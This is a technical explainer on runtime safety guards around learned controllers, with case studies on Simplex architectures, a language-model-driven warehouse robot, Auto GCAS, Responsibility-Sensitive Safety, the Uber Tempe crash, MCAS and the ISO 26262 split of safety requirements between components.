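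The redundancy could not correct this. The first computer's monitor channel detected a discrepancy because the two channels had read the sensors at slightly different times. Another computer took over the elevators about two seconds after the pitch-down began, but it used the same algorithm and sensor data, and the aircraft pitched down again less than three minutes later.

If the computers had used the median of the three readings, the spikes from unit 1 would have had no effect. The designers had rejected the median because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote a correct reading from the left. The algorithm they chose instead protected against this shared fault but introduced another.

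Testing would have been very unlikely to reveal the problem. ATSB reports that the sensor unit's fault occurred three times in over 128 million hours of operation, and that the algorithm caused a pitch-down on one flight in over 28 million flight hours. This rate was within the certification limit for an accident of this severity. Peer reviews, simulations and a formal safety assessment had not revealed the flaw, partly because nobody had fully considered what frequent spikes from one unit would do. Littlewood and Rushby cite the accident as evidence that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

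According to ATSB (2011), Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that incorrect data from any one unit no longer affects it. Airbus also reviewed how the computers processed other readings from the same units, and added what it learned about patterns of incorrect data to its guidance for system designers.

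## Stacks with more than two tiers

The delivery vehicle has one learned part and one guard at a time. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language may have several learned parts, which make decisions at different speeds. Suppose a warehouse uses a wheeled robot with an arm to move goods between numbered bays. A language model (or a vision-language model, if it also interprets camera images) reads the staff's instructions and chooses tasks. A learned planner proposes a path for each task, a conventional controller makes the wheels and arm follow the path, and a simple circuit limits speed and force at the motors. This table gives an illustrative design, with invented figures:

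| Tier | Decision rate | Authority | Evidence | Guard | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Every few seconds to minutes | Chooses the item and the destination | Tests on sample instructions | Rules about permitted tasks | Return to the dock |
| Learned planner | Once a second | Proposes a path | Simulation and trial runs | Check for closed areas and obstacles | Stop at the end of the last approved path |
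| Controller | 50 times a second | Sets wheel speeds and arm movements | Stability proof and tests | Safety filter, which corrects unsafe commands | Brake smoothly to a halt |
| Motor limits | 1,000 times a second | Reduce speed and force, or cut the power | Proof of a small program, hardware tests | None, since this is the last tier | Brakes that engage without power |

At 1.5 m/s, the robot travels 1.5 m between two checks of its path. If a worker steps into the aisle half a second after a check, only the faster tiers can react in time.

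### One bad instruction

Suppose a supervisor tells the robot to take a drum of calcium hypochlorite to bay 9 as fast as possible, through the packing hall. The hall is closed to robots because people work there. Bay 9 holds solvents, and calcium hypochlorite, a swimming-pool disinfectant, can start a fire if it touches them. The supervisor has confused two bay numbers. The instruction then passes down the stack:

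1. The language model turns the instruction into a task with an item, a destination and a priority. It might notice the danger, but the only evidence that it will is its test record. The task guard finds "move a drum to a bay" on its list of permitted tasks and approves it.
2. The planner proposes the shortest path, through the packing hall. The path guard rejects it because the map marks the hall as closed, and the planner proposes a longer way round.
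3. The controller tries to drive at 3 m/s. The safety filter limits the speed to 1.5 m/s and slows the robot further when a worker crosses the aisle.
4. The motor limits keep the arm's grip below the force that would crush the drum. The robot sets it down gently beside the solvents.

The guards prevented a forbidden entry, excessive speed, a collision and a crushed drum, but not the dangerous storage. The lower tiers could not detect it because the instruction reaches the controller as positions and speeds, which would be the same for a drum of water of equal weight. Any guard at the motors that stopped the hypochlorite would therefore also stop the water, which is the most extreme form of Wan and colleagues' limit on situations that a guard cannot tell apart.

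### How guarantees combine

Each guard supports a claim about its own tier, but the warehouse needs a claim about the whole robot. Two years before Neural Simplex, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, showed how to derive such a claim from the separate parts. They give each component a contract, which states what the component guarantees as long as its inputs meet certain assumptions. Their proof rule is short:

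If M₁ guarantees q whenever p holds, and M₂ always guarantees p, then M₁ and M₂ together always guarantee q.

For example, the path guard might guarantee that the robot keeps clear of the shelves if its position estimate is accurate to 10 cm. If the positioning program always achieves that accuracy, the two together keep the robot clear of the shelves. The argument cannot become circular because M₁ relies on M₂ but M₂ does not rely on M₁.

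Contracts let engineers work out the switching rule for each component separately, using only what the other components guarantee. Without contracts, they would have to analyse every combination of controllers. If each of *n* tiers can run its normal controller or its fallback, there are 2ⁿ combinations, each with its own recoverable region. The warehouse robot's three upper tiers have eight combinations.

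Every tier may be in its fallback at once, so Phan and colleagues require that the combined fallbacks keep the system safe. The warehouse robot could violate this requirement. The language model's fallback is to return to the dock, but the planner's is to stop at the end of the last approved path. If both take over, the robot stops wherever that path ends, which might be in front of a fire exit.

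### A rover that must not run out of power

Phan and colleagues' case study is the Quickbot, a small wheeled rover that has to visit a list of targets. It has no map of obstacles or power stations, and it may have to recharge on the way.

| Component | Update period | Normal controller | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission planning | 0.2 s | Chooses the next target | Sends the rover back to the last power station it passed |
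| Navigation | 0.1 s | Steers towards the target and stops for obstacles | Retraces the recorded route |
| Inner loop and physical rover | 0.05 s | Turns the requested velocities into wheel speeds | None |

Mission planning has to ensure that the rover never runs out of power. It switches to its fallback when the battery level B meets this condition:

B ≤ E₁ + E₂ + E₁₈₀ + (1 + ε)F

E₁ is the most energy the rover could use before the next check, and E₂ is the most it would need to retrace that stretch. E₁₈₀ is the energy for turning round, and F is what the rover has used since the last power station. The constant ε allows for the way back costing more than the way out. The proof has three steps:

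1. Suppose the rover carries on because B is above the threshold. By the next check it has used at most E₁, so it has more than E₂ + E₁₈₀ + (1 + ε)F left.
2. The way back now consists of the new stretch, which costs at most E₂, and the old way back, which costs at most (1 + ε)F. The rover therefore still has enough energy to turn round and reach the station.
3. Once the rover has turned round, each stretch of the way back reduces the battery level and the energy still needed by the same amount. The rover therefore reaches the station before the battery is empty.

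The second step relies on navigation. Only the fallback that retraces the route guarantees that the old way back takes at most (1 + ε)F. The normal controller would head straight for the station and might meet an unknown obstacle.

Navigation's contract therefore requires that the return trip use at most (1 + ε)F if mission planning is in its fallback. Any navigation controller meets this requirement while mission planning is in its normal mode, but only the retracing controller meets it once mission planning switches. Navigation must therefore switch at the same moment, even though nothing has gone wrong in navigation. Phan and colleagues call this coordinated switching, and they connect mission planning's decision module directly to navigation's.

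The proof that the rover avoids collisions also relies on two controllers. Navigation's normal controller contains a smaller Simplex system that stops the rover before it hits anything, so the outward route is free of collisions. Because the obstacles never move, the route is also free of collisions on the way back.

In a Matlab simulation with two targets and three power stations, the rover turned back with 29.07 of its 100 units of energy left and reached the station with 0.07. Phan and colleagues take this as a sign that the rule wastes little energy on caution. But they had set ε to zero because their simulation contained no errors. If the return trip had used 5% more energy than expected, the battery would have run out before the rover arrived.

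The proofs also depend on Phan and colleagues' assumption that the bottom component satisfies a contract under which the rover can stop instantly. A warehouse also has moving obstacles, and if a forklift parks across the recorded route, neither the energy proof nor the collision proof applies.

The case study also shows why a slow tier needs a fast guard. E₁ and E₂ are 2.032 units each and E₁₈₀ is 1.524, so the rover keeps about 5.6 units in reserve beyond the energy it needs to return. If mission planning checked the battery only every five seconds, E₁ and E₂ would be 25 times as large, and the reserve would exceed a full battery. A language model may take several seconds to choose a task, so its guard has to run much more often than the model.

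Phan and colleagues also outline a proof that the rover visits all its targets by a deadline, but they report no simulation of this version, which needs a map. Navigation's fallback guarantees a maximum travel time between any two points, and mission planning switches to its own fallback while there is still enough time to visit the remaining targets at that pace. The design suggests that a guard can protect the completion of a task as well as a physical limit, if someone can define the task as precisely as a list of targets and a deadline.

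Zheng and colleagues treat a learned component's contract as a description of expected behaviour, not a guarantee. If three contracts each fail on at most one trip in 1,000, all three hold on at least 997 trips in 1,000, whether or not the failures are related. But that calculation needs a failure rate for each contract, and Zheng and colleagues list combining proofs, test results and field records into one claim as an unsolved problem. They add that a company may be able to replace a learned component without verifying the whole machine again if it can show that the new component meets the same contracts.

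### Guards that need guards

The warehouse robot's path guard may itself need a neural network to detect people early enough. For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby propose their layers of guards, which end with a conventionally assured one. The robot might have three:

| Guard | How it detects a person | Response | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera guard | Neural network | Slows down and keeps its distance | Close passes and sudden stops |
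| Lidar guard | Geometry, without learning | Stops | Collisions with obstacles tall enough to detect |
| Bumper switch | Physical contact | Cuts power to the wheels | Continued pushing after contact |

The evidence becomes stronger towards the bottom of the table, but the guards prevent less. Conventional engineering can make the bumper switch very reliable, but the switch acts only after the robot has touched someone. The strongest claim the maker can support is therefore that the robot will not keep pushing against a person, which is much weaker than claiming it will not hit anyone.

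Engineers can estimate the collision risk by treating the planner and the camera guard as one complex channel and testing them together, since poor light could make both fail. Suppose the pair would hit a person in one encounter in 1,000, and the lidar guard's probability of imperfection is 0.01. Littlewood and Rushby's bound is then one collision in 100,000 encounters, leaving aside faults common to both channels.

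Bloomfield and Rushby add layers inside the learned component, which can have its own guardrails, and outside the machine, where the organisation that runs it can act as a further layer. But they point out that many failures of complex systems come from unexpected interactions between components that each meet their requirements. Every additional guard creates more of these interactions. For instance, the camera guard might steer the robot away from a worker and towards a shelf, and the lidar guard might then stop it in the middle of a busy aisle.

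### Proposals for large learned models

In the second half of 2026, three groups applied similar ideas to language models and other large learned systems. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a system built by their company, MSBAI, with separate tiers for planning, action and navigation. Learned components propose actions, a rules engine checks the consequential ones against hard limits, and a validated reference, such as a physics simulation, makes the final decision. Language models mainly translate people's requests into structured records with types and units, and are not allowed to make consequential decisions. More specialised learned models make most of the proposals.

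The most complete measurements come from aerodynamic simulations that the system set up for aircraft shapes it had not seen before. In an earlier version, under 1% of simulations reached a stable solution. A new program for dividing the space around the aircraft into a grid raised this to 39%, and learned settings for that program raised it to 74% (74 of 100 simulations). This is good evidence that the learned part is useful, but weak evidence about physical safety, because a failed simulation only wastes computer time.

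Grosvenor and colleagues' simulation of aircraft teams is closer to the warehouse robot. The researchers supplied each team's course, and a learned policy flew the aircraft. Rules exclude tactics that too few aircraft or radio links could support, but no verified rule keeps the aircraft apart. A controller just weighs the distance between them against other objectives. With more training, the share of successful simulations rose from 56.1% to 69.5%, but the share with a collision also rose, from 2.1% to 3.9%.

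For a small nuclear reactor, Grosvenor and colleagues propose a gate that would simulate about 100 variations of each control action before allowing it. They have built a simplified simulation of reactor control but describe the gate as a research target.

In a research agenda that reports no new experiments, Zheng and colleagues propose that foundation models should help to interpret a scene, describe its objects and relations explicitly, and suggest plans. This whole chain is the advanced controller in a Simplex design, backed by a verified controller that can brake, hover or abort. A shield blocks or changes any single action that breaks a rule, and the verified controller takes over if the assumptions behind the whole chain no longer hold. Some of the thresholds for these interventions, such as how much uncertainty is acceptable, have to come from tests, and Zheng and colleagues stress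 that such a threshold is not a formal guarantee.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that evaluates language models' advice to operators of industrial plants. A model may correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor and still recommend an action that relies on a doubtful sensor reading or exceeds its authority. The program therefore judges the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. It runs offline and cannot stop a machine, but the warehouse robot's task guard would need similar checks.

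Each proposal goes through five checks, which cover its completeness, its evidence, its treatment of the hazard, its authority and procedure, and its predicted physical consequences. A proposal that fails any check gets no score. Those that pass are ranked by a formula in which authority and procedure count for only a fifth of the score. If the formula also applied to proposals that failed, one that exceeded its authority but was otherwise perfect could still score 0.8 out of 1.

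The program distinguishes models that only advise, models that propose actions for a person to approve, and models that act within fixed limits. A model's authority can shrink during an episode, for instance when sensors become unreliable, but the model cannot extend it by claiming that a wider action is necessary. The correct answer can be to hold back, verify a reading or refer the decision to someone else. Misra and colleagues have described two plants, a chemical reactor and a distillation column, and the second description includes a case in which the model must refer the decision upwards. They report no results for any language model, so they have not yet shown how often a correct diagnosis leads to unacceptable advice.

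### A harmful task within every limit

The warehouse robot's guards prevented dangers that engineers can define in terms of quantities the robot can measure or look up: the distance to the nearest obstacle, the force in the gripper, the speed of the wheels and the position on a map. Storing the drum was dangerous because of what the drum and the bay contained. Better brakes or a more precise safety filter would not have helped, because the robot exceeded no physical limit when it put the drum down.

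Guards need precisely defined requirements, and Zheng and colleagues call the shortage of such requirements the specification bottleneck. Safety requirements are spread across regulations, procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations. Even "maintain a safe distance" is imprecise until someone specifies the situation.

The warehouse could narrow the set of tasks. With 500 products and 40 bays, there are 20,000 possible deliveries. If safety staff sort the products into ten hazard classes, they have only 400 combinations to review, and they can forbid deliveries of oxidisers such as calcium hypochlorite to the solvent bays. This would have blocked the supervisor's instruction. But a sequence of permitted tasks can still be harmful. If bay 12 is empty and may hold either oxidisers or solvents, two permitted deliveries can put them side by side. A short task list also removes much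 of the reason for using a language model, which is its ability to handle requests nobody foresaw.

A rule-based check can catch the problem in bay 12 by looking up the bay's current contents before each delivery, but it needs a rule for every kind of harm and accurate information to apply the rules to. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that missing procedures or incorrect constraints in a plant description can produce misleading verdicts. Even with correct rules, the check will approve the delivery if the language model records the hypochlorite as "cleaning supplies" or the drum has the wrong label. Zheng and colleagues describe the general problem as formally correct reasoning about an incorrect world model.

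Human approval can catch harms that no rule covers, but people need time and information to judge each request. If one person oversees 20 robots and each sends 30 approval requests an hour, the person has six seconds per request. Grosvenor and colleagues cite field studies in which one person could supervise 100 robots, but the workload repeatedly exceeded the threshold for overload. Misra and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong recommendation can contribute to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily. In the warehouse, the supervisor gave the bad instruction and might confirm it if asked.

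The warehouse could instead ask a second person to approve only deliveries of hazardous goods. If these make up 2% of the total, the second person has five minutes for each. But the warehouse then needs a rule to identify hazardous deliveries, and a delivery with an unforeseen danger will probably be among the 98% that go ahead without approval.

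## Guards in service on aircraft and cars

Flying into the ground is much easier to define than storing a drum in the wrong bay, and a map shows where the ground is. Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose track of which way is up or pass out in a tight turn. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

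Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

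### How Auto GCAS works

Auto GCAS is a Simplex design with one fallback, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. On the F-16, it repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now.
2. It compares this path with a stored terrain map, to which the engineers have added a safety buffer.
3. If the path touches the buffered terrain, an autopilot flies the recovery.
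4. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the pilot regains control.

Engineers could verify this one manoeuvre in advance, and pilots already knew it from their training. In the F-22's simpler version, the pilot sets a minimum altitude, which the software treats as the ground, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. A fixed altitude is easier to check than a terrain map, but it protects the aircraft only where the ground is well below that altitude.

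The designers ranked their requirements, and preventing collisions came last:

| Priority | Requirement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do no harm | The pilot can interrupt a recovery. The system does not act if a subsystem it needs has failed, or during aerial refuelling. |
| 2 | Do not interfere | The system does not act during landings. The pilot can turn it off or choose a lower level of protection. |
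| 3 | Prevent collisions | The recovery starts when the predicted path meets the buffered terrain and ends as soon as the aircraft will clear it. |

This order means the system sometimes does not act when a crash is possible. For example, if the navigation unit fails, the software might register an upright aircraft as upside down, and its recovery maneuver could fly the aircraft into the ground. The designers preferred to go without protection in such cases. Hobbs and colleagues report that the order was critical to the system's acceptance.

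### Acting late enough for pilots to accept it

In a 1995 study, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground at different speeds and angles to find out when a recovery would annoy them. The pilots pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, then rated their timing and anxiety. Engineers used the results to define a nuisance-free recovery as one that begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground.

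Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call this interval the nuisance budget. Earlier systems used height above the ground instead of time. A fighter at 800 mph loses about 360 m of height in 1.5 seconds with its nose 42° down, but only about 47 m at 5° down. A fixed height limit would act too late in the steep dive or needlessly in the shallow one.

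Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to win their trust. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who thought a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Needless interventions can therefore reduce the number of crashes the guard prevents, because it can't prevent any while it is off.

The system was designed to prevent up to 98% of the ground collisions in the historical record. A guard that misses one crash in 50 is weak by the standards of a reactor protection system, but it is very useful when the pilot rarely needs it. Before the system entered service, a test team flew it for 141 hours and recorded about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

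### Counting saves and needless pull-ups

The latest official total of aircraft saved by Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system, is 12 F-16s and three F-22s, which The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) attributes to the Air Force. The US Navy still used these figures in a November 2025 release. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots for the 12 F-16s. With one pilot in each F-22, that makes 15 aircraft and 16 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a lower count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

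The totals depend partly on judgment. Popular Science reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted all three F-22 incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin counted only one, a 2020 incident over Alaska in which the system recovered an inverted aircraft from a dive at about 600 mph. In a 2016 incident, the system only sounded a warning, and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself. The Safety Center counted this as a save because he had not realised how low he was and might have hit the water without the warning.

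Lockheed Martin does not say how many needless pull-ups occurred alongside its 12 saves, so its figures do not show how well the system meets its second requirement in service. The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) gives more detail about the tests of a related system for older Marine Corps F/A-18s, which takes control only after the pilot has ignored every warning. One squadron spent 16 flights over desert and mountains looking for false warnings and recoveries. Even if it found none, 16 flights alone could not rule out a needless recovery on one flight in six, at 95% confidence. The aircraft also behaved as the simulator had predicted, which is stronger evidence because engineers can then use the simulator to examine many more cases.

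In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2024) tested a civil version of the system for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It prevented 98.5% of collisions in over 60,000 simulated conditions. But when they checked it against recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, they found it would have intervened needlessly on over 30% of them, especially near airports, where ordinary aircraft fly low and descend.

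Auto GCAS is good evidence that a simple guard can take over from a more capable controller in time, but that controller is a human pilot, so it is not evidence about learned controllers. A neural network might approach the ground far more often than a pilot, or in ways that no pilot would. The guard also relies on equipment that can fail. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed in 2026, a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews (*F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？*, 2026) that Auto GCAS could not have helped if the mission computer had failed, because it takes its data from that computer.

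### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A, a modified F-16, lets an experimental program fly the aircraft while pilots on board can take back control. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced in 2024 that programs trained by machine learning had flown it against a human-piloted F-16 in 2023. SlashGear's *A Human Pilot Battled An AI-Controlled F-16 In A Real Dogfight* reports that the Air Force considered the AI about as good as its human opponent.

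The learned program controlled the aircraft's manoeuvres. The aircraft's own software could disconnect it if the aircraft approached preset limits, and the safety pilots could disconnect it at any time. The Air Force said that the pilots never had to disconnect it during the dogfights. This result is encouraging, but a few carefully planned flights cannot establish a low failure rate. The tests also do not show that a verified program could have kept the aircraft safe alone, because the safety pilots were the final guard.

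In late 2025, the X-62A evaded a simulated missile without any action by its pilot, according to Defense One (2026). SlashGear reports that the Swedish company Saab installed its AI pilot, Centaur, on a Gripen E fighter instead of a special test aircraft like the X-62A. Both cases show what learned controllers can do, but not how much a guard reduces the risk.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

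Other drivers move, unlike the ground, so a car's guard has to make assumptions about them. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of such assumptions in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), has rules for following distance, cutting in, right of way and places where something may be hidden from view.

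For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

d = vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the following car's speed, *T* its response time, *a* the most it could accelerate during that time, and *b* the braking it will then apply at least. The car in front travels at speed *w* and brakes at no more than *c*. The first three terms match the Simplex switching distance for a stationary obstacle, and the last is the distance that the front car covers while it brakes.

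Suppose the delivery vehicle is following a car and both are travelling at 15 m/s. The delivery vehicle takes 0.5 s to respond, during which it could accelerate at 3 m/s², and then brakes at 6 m/s² or more. It could therefore travel up to 30.6 m before stopping. If the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it travels at least 14.1 m, so the minimum distance between them is 30.6 − 14.1 = 16.5 m.

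The required distance depends heavily on how hard the front car is assumed to brake. If that car could brake at 10 m/s², the delivery vehicle would need 19.3 m. If the front car hit a stopped lorry and stopped almost instantly, a vehicle following at 16.5 m could run into it at 13 m/s. Designers could allow for this by making the vehicle always keep the 30.6 m that a stationary obstacle requires, but on a busy road other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the vehicle would have to slow down each time.

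Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions happen if all road users follow the RSS rules. If only one car follows them, the proof guarantees only that this car will not cause a collision. Another driver can still run into it from behind. RSS also takes the positions and speeds of other cars as given, so, like any guard that relies on perception, it can fail when perception misses an obstacle.

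### How manufacturers describe their safety layers

In the past two years, several companies have described systems in which a learned model plans the driving and a more conventional layer limits it. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026) explains General Motors' approach. Agarwal, who directs the company's onboard autonomy work, considers traditional systems with separate modules easier to validate but harder to extend to new situations than a single network that goes directly from sensor data to a path.

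In GM's design, learned encoders turn sensor data into an internal representation. One part of the system uses this representation to produce readable outputs, such as a map and the tracks of other road users, and another uses it to propose a path. Guardrails then check the path against physics, drivable space and safety margins.

In Agarwal's description, the guardrails may not be independent of the path. They can use the map and tracks, which come from the same encoders as the path, so one encoder error could affect both the path and the guardrails' checks. Readable outputs help engineers find such errors during testing but do not prevent them. Agarwal writes that adding guardrails to an end-to-end network leaves validation difficult, and he relies on the additional structure to make it easier. He gives no test results showing how much it helps.

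At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA described a more separate arrangement, in which software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end AI system alongside a conventional driving system. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said an evaluator lets the learned system drive when it is confident and otherwise uses the conventional one. If the learned system rates its own confidence, this is the kind of rule Wan and colleagues warn against.

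Mobileye uses RSS and also builds redundancy into perception, with one subsystem based on cameras and another on radar and lidar. Its paper *A Safety Architecture for Self-Driving Systems* (2024) describes a design with three parts: a primary system, a guardian that checks the primary's output, and a fallback that takes over if the guardian rejects it. The design gives a wrong result only if at least two of the three parts are wrong. If each part were wrong once in 1,000 cases and their errors were independent, the design would fail about three times in a million. But the errors may well coincide, as they did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Bad weather, for instance, could cause errors in several parts at once.

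In these descriptions, the companies explain how they intend to limit learned driving, but they give no failure rates for the guard. To support the asymmetric argument, a company would have to publish how often its learned planner proposes something dangerous, how often the guard misses it, and how often the guard intervenes needlessly. A low crash rate for the whole car would be valuable evidence of safety, but it would not show how much the planner and the guard each contributed.

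### The brakes in the Tempe crash

The Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had two systems that could have braked for her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained in its 2019 report why neither did so in time:

| Braking function | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking | Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving | The two companies' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands |
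| Uber's braking in the first second after it detected an emergency | The software suppressed it | Uber wanted to avoid hard manoeuvres in response to false alarms |
| Uber's full braking after that second | The software did not apply it unless it could still prevent the collision | The design relied on the human operator and only slowed the car gradually while sounding an alert |

Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph. It waited one second, then sounded the alert and began to slow the car. The operator, who had been looking at a phone, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, or about 17 m/s. Braking at 7 m/s² for the whole 1.2 seconds would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 8 m/s. This figure is slightly optimistic because real brakes take a moment to reach full force, but a collision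 at half the speed is much more survivable.

In Volvo's simulations for the investigation, its own emergency braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed failings in Uber's safety management among the contributing factors. Uber later removed the one-second delay, allowed full braking even when it could only reduce the impact, and kept Volvo's emergency braking active during automated driving.

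Uber had a real reason for the delay, since a test car that often brakes hard for nothing is also dangerous. But the delay applied to real emergencies as well as false alarms, and it removed the time when braking was most useful. The design then depended on a person staying alert through many hours when the car needed no help.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), by contrast, caused harm by intervening when it should have done nothing. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. When a sensor indicated such an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

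MCAS was simple but had a great deal of authority. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5°, and MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilots corrected the movement. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight. An early version also required a high g-force reading and could move the stabiliser by only 0.6°. Boeing removed the g-force requirement and raised the limit when it extended MCAS to lower speeds.

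On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor that MCAS used read about 21° too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. Another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The MCAS software moved the stabiliser as specified, so verifying its code against the specification would not have prevented these crashes. The specification was at fault, as it was when false angle-of-attack readings made the Qantas aircraft pitch down near Learmonth in 2008. Boeing had also assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract an unwanted activation, although its flight manuals did not mention MCAS.

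The first requirement of Auto GCAS addresses this kind of failure. A failed subsystem must prevent an automatic recovery, and the pilot must be able to interrupt one. Boeing added similar limits when it redesigned MCAS. The system now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by 5.5° or more. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always override it by pulling on the control column. A faulty sensor now leaves the aircraft without MCAS, but the FAA accepted this because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without it.

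### False emergency braking

Ordinary cars provide the most experience with guards that brake needlessly. In the nine months to February 2022, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, received 354 complaints about unexpected braking in recent Tesla models, about 416,000 of which were on the road. In 2024 it expanded an investigation of emergency braking in Hondas to nearly three million vehicles. Complaints do not give a reliable failure rate, because most drivers never complain and some may misjudge what happened.

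Needless braking can also cause collisions. In 2024, two motorcyclists ran into the backs of test cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after the cars braked suddenly. Zoox's automated system was driving the cars, so these crashes are evidence about the danger of needless braking and not about a separate guard. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in 2025 to change the software.

A fault that each driver rarely sees can happen often across a fleet. Suppose an emergency braking system brakes needlessly once in 10,000 hours, and three million cars each drive 300 hours a year. An average driver would see this happen once in 33 years, but the fleet would have 90,000 such events every year. If one in 1,000 of them led to a crash, there would be 90 crashes a year, which the manufacturer would have to weigh against the crashes the system prevented.

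NHTSA's 2024 rule on emergency braking therefore includes two tests in which a car must not brake hard. In one, it drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, and in the other, it passes between two parked cars. The steel plate poses the same problem as the delivery vehicle's manhole cover. Passing both tests shows that the system handles these two situations, but not how often it will brake needlessly on real roads.

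Making the guard wait for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays braking for real obstacles, as it did in the Uber car. A guard can brake gently at first while it checks whether the obstacle is real. If the maker of the delivery vehicle disables the guard on streets with many manhole covers, it can no longer claim the guard's protection there.

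## How standards credit a guarded architecture

A manufacturer that puts a guard around a learned component usually hopes to do less safety work on the component. How much less depends on its industry's standards, which assign each part of a machine a level based on the harm its failure could cause. Higher levels require more analysis, review and testing. Under some standards, a part can have a lower level if an independent part meets the full level for the same hazard.

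### Splitting a requirement in a car

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in cars, has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A to D. QM (quality management) ranks below them and means the company's ordinary quality process is enough. Engineers choose the level from how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily a driver could prevent it. The delivery vehicle has no driver and works among pedestrians, so "do not hit a detected stationary obstacle" would probably be an ASIL D requirement.

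The standard lets engineers split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements in three ways: D and QM, C and A, or B and B. For the delivery vehicle, the first split would work like this:

1. The braking program gets the requirement "brake fully whenever a detected obstacle is within the switching distance", at ASIL D. When one element protects against another's errors, ISO 26262 recommends giving the higher level to the protecting element.
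2. The network gets the requirement "propose no path through a detected obstacle", at QM.
3. The engineers check that each requirement would be enough by itself to meet the original one.
4. They look for single faults that could defeat both elements, and for faults in the network that could disturb the braking program.
5. Parts that both elements need, such as the brakes, stay at ASIL D.

This split reduces the work required on the network but not on the braking program. A split into B and B would share the work more evenly, but the network would then have to meet ASIL B, and the standard's software methods assume that engineers can trace each requirement to a part of the design. Bloomfield and Rushby note that cars already contain software without an ASIL.

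If the maker removes the radar and both elements use the same camera, neither will react to a parked van when the image freezes on an empty road. The shared camera therefore has to meet ASIL D by itself. For random hardware faults, the ASIL D target is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and splitting a requirement between elements does not relax that target. If the camera freezes once in a million hours, a self-test has to catch more than 99% of the freezes.

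The problem is worse if a neural network turns the camera images into the list of obstacles that both elements use. That network would also need ASIL D, which the split was supposed to avoid. This problem can be easy to miss when the requirements cover only "detected" obstacles, because both elements still meet them if the network overlooks the van, so the maker needs a separate requirement for detection. ISO 26262 deals mainly with malfunctions, while its companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but do not perform well enough.

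Needless hard braking is a separate hazard, and the same split does not help with it, because the braking program can add braking but cannot cancel the network's. The network would therefore have to meet the requirement "do not brake hard without a reason" at its full level. To avoid this, the designers could add a simple program that limits the network to 3 m/s² of braking, so that only the braking program can brake harder.

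### Development levels in aircraft

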